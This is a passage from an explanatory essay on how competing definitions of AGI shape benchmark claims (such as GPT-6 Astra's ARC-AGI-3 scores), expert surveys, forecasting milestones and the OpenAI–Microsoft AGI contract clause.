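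The argument over which score to use is about which resources the machine may have. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports only the 99.9% score and says in a footnote that OpenAI's harness changes two settings to match real use better. Its table compares this score with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The footnote applies only to Astra, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the harness.

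The human players had no notepad, but they remembered their train of thought from one move to the next. By Firestone's standard for fair comparisons between species, the Provider Adapter seems closer to their situation. The standard harness is more like asking someone with severe amnesia to play from her own notes. It measures a useful skill, because anyone who works on a project for years has to write notes that will make sense later. But a low score with this harness does not show that Astra cannot learn the games. The wide definition concerns what a system can achieve with the resources it could really have, so 99.9% is the relevant score.

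Even that score is weak evidence about the rest of the wide definition. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who each attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, so ARC-AGI-3 in effect compares AI with what ordinary people can learn in about ten minutes. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only those who completed it. Astra with the Provider Adapter still needed about half as many actions on average. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize points out that the real world is much more open-ended.

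ARC Prize also tried a harness that let Astra write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, another to handle combat and a third to predict where patrols would move. It built specialised tools for an unfamiliar game, much as an AI system could learn Go by building a Go player. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because the human players could not run code.

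### Hard mathematics and ordinary work

Astra has contributed to mathematics that no person had managed to do. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped reduce it to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had not changed for over 80 years. According to Huxiu, OpenAI announced in August that an internal version had solved ten open problems, including one from 1999, and published proofs that a computer could check.

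Judged by this work alone, AI would be near the top of the wide definition's standard for mathematics. But OpenAI reports much lower scores for more ordinary work. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of using computers, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. OpenAI gives no human scores for these tests, so an ordinary employee might do no better.

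The Epoch AI study is stronger evidence, because Hong found that no model met the employee standard on any task. But Epoch's employees are specialists, and running a shop is closer to everyday life. An AI ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself, and Huxiu reports that it fell behind on the rent, carelessly granted staff leave, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Many human-run shops also lose money, and one shop proves little. Still, most adults would know to pay the rent, and it is strange that AI can improve on the best number theorists but can't do this reliably.

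In mathematics, AI reached exceptional achievements while it was still failing at ordinary work. Legg's minimal and full AGI are roughly meant to be reached in the opposite order, with the level of an ordinary adult coming before the achievements of geniuses. Someone whose standard is an average adult could therefore conclude that AGI is further away than someone whose standard is important discoveries would. The last ability an AI needs to meet the wide definition may be keeping a small business going for a year, rather than developing a new theory of physics.

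Even in technical fields, the leading model depends on the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. These differences are small, but people could disagree about which model is closer to AGI depending on whether they give more weight to mathematics or programming.

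In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI moderately, as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. By this definition, he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition resembles Ngo's t-AGI without the time limit. He admits that it leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is just one task among many, so an AI that clearly met it would not necessarily be able to replace most workers.

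### A 69-year difference in one survey

Forecasts depend on the definition too, sometimes in ways that make no logical sense. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median date was 2047. Others forecast when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their median date was 2116.

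Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That requirement should not account for the difference, because both groups in the survey were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

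A more likely explanation is a framing effect, in which two ways of asking what should be nearly the same question produce different answers. Respondents asked about occupations first considered particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon. Those asked about "every task" could easily imagine a computer doing them all while forgetting the surgeon's manual skill, the patient who panics and the decision to stop an operation. No respondent answered both questions, so nobody had to confront the contradiction.

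The framing of the question also affects forecasts, even when the definition stays the same. When respondents are asked for the chance of reaching the milestone within a certain number of years, their answers tend to imply later dates than when they are asked for the year by which it would have a certain chance. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move the estimate for a single definition by 10 to 15 years. That is about as large as the change in the date for every task between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

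This was still the most recent large survey of experts when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026. By then, prediction markets and models based on computing power had already moved to dates in the 2030s, and the survey's answers are now three years old. Sarma and colleagues also caution that definitions explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation, use the same definition and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

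### Milestones based on what a company would choose

The AI Futures Project avoids the word AGI in its main forecasts and defines milestones by whether an AI company would rather give up its human staff or its AI. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), an Automated Coder exists when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.

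These definitions implicitly include long projects, teamwork and judgement, because a company that chose badly would soon notice what its AI could not do. But an AI could reach either milestone without being able to do everything people do. Suppose that firing its engineers would reduce a company's software output by a third, while giving up AI would reduce it by two thirds. The company would rather fire the engineers, so the AI would count as an Automated Coder even though a third of the output still depended on people.

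Forecasting these milestones also requires a decision about time. The group originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. In the spring, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid 2028. One reason was that he now thought an Automated Coder needed an 80% time horizon of about one year instead of three. If the horizon doubled every four months, his estimate at the time, this change alone would bring the date forward by

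log₂(3) × 4 months ≈ 6.3 months

He made the change because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not because he had measured how long a horizon the job requires. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and called this a huge weakness of the method. Critics of Ngo's t-AGI raise the same doubt about work that takes longer than a year.

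By November the group's dates had moved much closer. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

| Milestone | Who made the forecast, and when | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2047 (median) |
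| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2116 (median) |
| Minimal AGI | Legg, December 2025 | About 2028 |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Cotra, January 2026 | More likely than not by 2036 |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid 2028 (median) |
| All human cognitive capabilities | Hassabis, October 2026 | 2028–2029 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 2027 |
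| AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The date when a forecast was made can matter more than the definition it uses. A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder, but the November forecast for the harder milestone gives an earlier arrival date than Kokotajlo's April forecast for the easier one.

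How much the definition matters also depends on how fast people expect AI to improve. The survey's respondents forecast a 69-year gap between AI that can do every task and AI that can do every occupation. The AI Futures Project thinks AI might go from replacing AI researchers to beating top experts at nearly everything within the same year, because automated researchers would speed up the development of better AI. If that is right, a company that met one definition would meet most of the others within months. If progress stalls after AI research is automated, perhaps because other work needs physical experiments or years of practical experience, the gap could be decades.

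A Superhuman AI Researcher would almost certainly satisfy the conclusion of the reinforcement learning (RL) argument, since designing RL agents is a large part of AI research. It might not meet the wide definition, because it could still be unable to compose a symphony or run a shop. An Automated Coder might not satisfy the argument's conclusion, because it might only write the code for agents that people had designed.

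### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also depended on what counted as AGI. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and eventually committed about $13 billion. In return it received, among other things, the right to use OpenAI's models in its products and a share of the revenue. Huxiu describes a clause that would end Microsoft's rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI. The clause was based on the idea that AGI would be too important to belong to a single company.

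Because the contract did not define AGI, OpenAI had an incentive to use a low standard, which would free it from its obligations sooner, while Microsoft had an incentive to insist on a high one. OpenAI could have made a reasonable case within a few years that it had reached AGI if the term meant matching people at short tasks, but Microsoft might have kept its rights for decades if it meant achieving everything humans can.

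In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a financial condition under which Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI's systems could generate around $100 billion in profits. This condition was much easier to check, but it measured business success rather than intelligence. A narrow program could meet it by selling advertising very well, and a system that made great scientific discoveries but gave them away would not meet it.

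The companies changed the agreement again in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that came after AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the experts were supposed to decide. The panel could have prevented OpenAI from making a self-serving declaration, but it could not have discovered the right definition by examining a model. Its members would have had to make the same choices as everyone else, such as whether to count Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 62.7% or 99.9%.

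In April 2026, according to Huxiu, the companies replaced these conditions with fixed dates. Microsoft's licence now lasts until 2032 and its share of the revenue until 2030, whatever OpenAI says about AGI. In September Brockman pointed out that the term AGI was no longer connected to the Microsoft agreement. Under the old clause, his remark that "we're there" could have started a dispute worth billions of dollars. Huxiu sensibly declines to infer a motive from the order of events, since companies can have many commercial reasons for preferring a fixed date.

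### When the borders start to matter

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out that people who seem to mean the same thing by AGI often differ in the details. They disagree about whether it has to match people or exceed them, and whether to define it by economically valuable work or by learning as efficiently as a human. She notes that these differences might not have mattered much if AI had progressed smoothly from mouse level to chimpanzee level to human level.

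Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who disagrees with parts of Toner's essay, compares AGI to a region with vague borders. From far away, everyone can agree on the direction, so the border's exact position starts to matter only on arrival. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* uses a similar comparison with a holiday in New York. At first, any convenient airport will do. As the trip gets closer, the travellers have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, and eventually which theatre and which seats.

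The history of the Microsoft clause fits this comparison well. The companies could leave AGI undefined in 2019, when it seemed far away, but they changed the clause in October 2025 and dropped it six months later. The post about New York goes further and treats disagreement over whether AGI exists as evidence that it is very close. That is less convincing, because a region can be large. Someone who drives into New York State at Buffalo has arrived by one definition but still has more than 350 miles to drive to Broadway. Unlike a traveller, AI can also be in two places at once, already well inside the border in mathematics but still outside it in running a shop.
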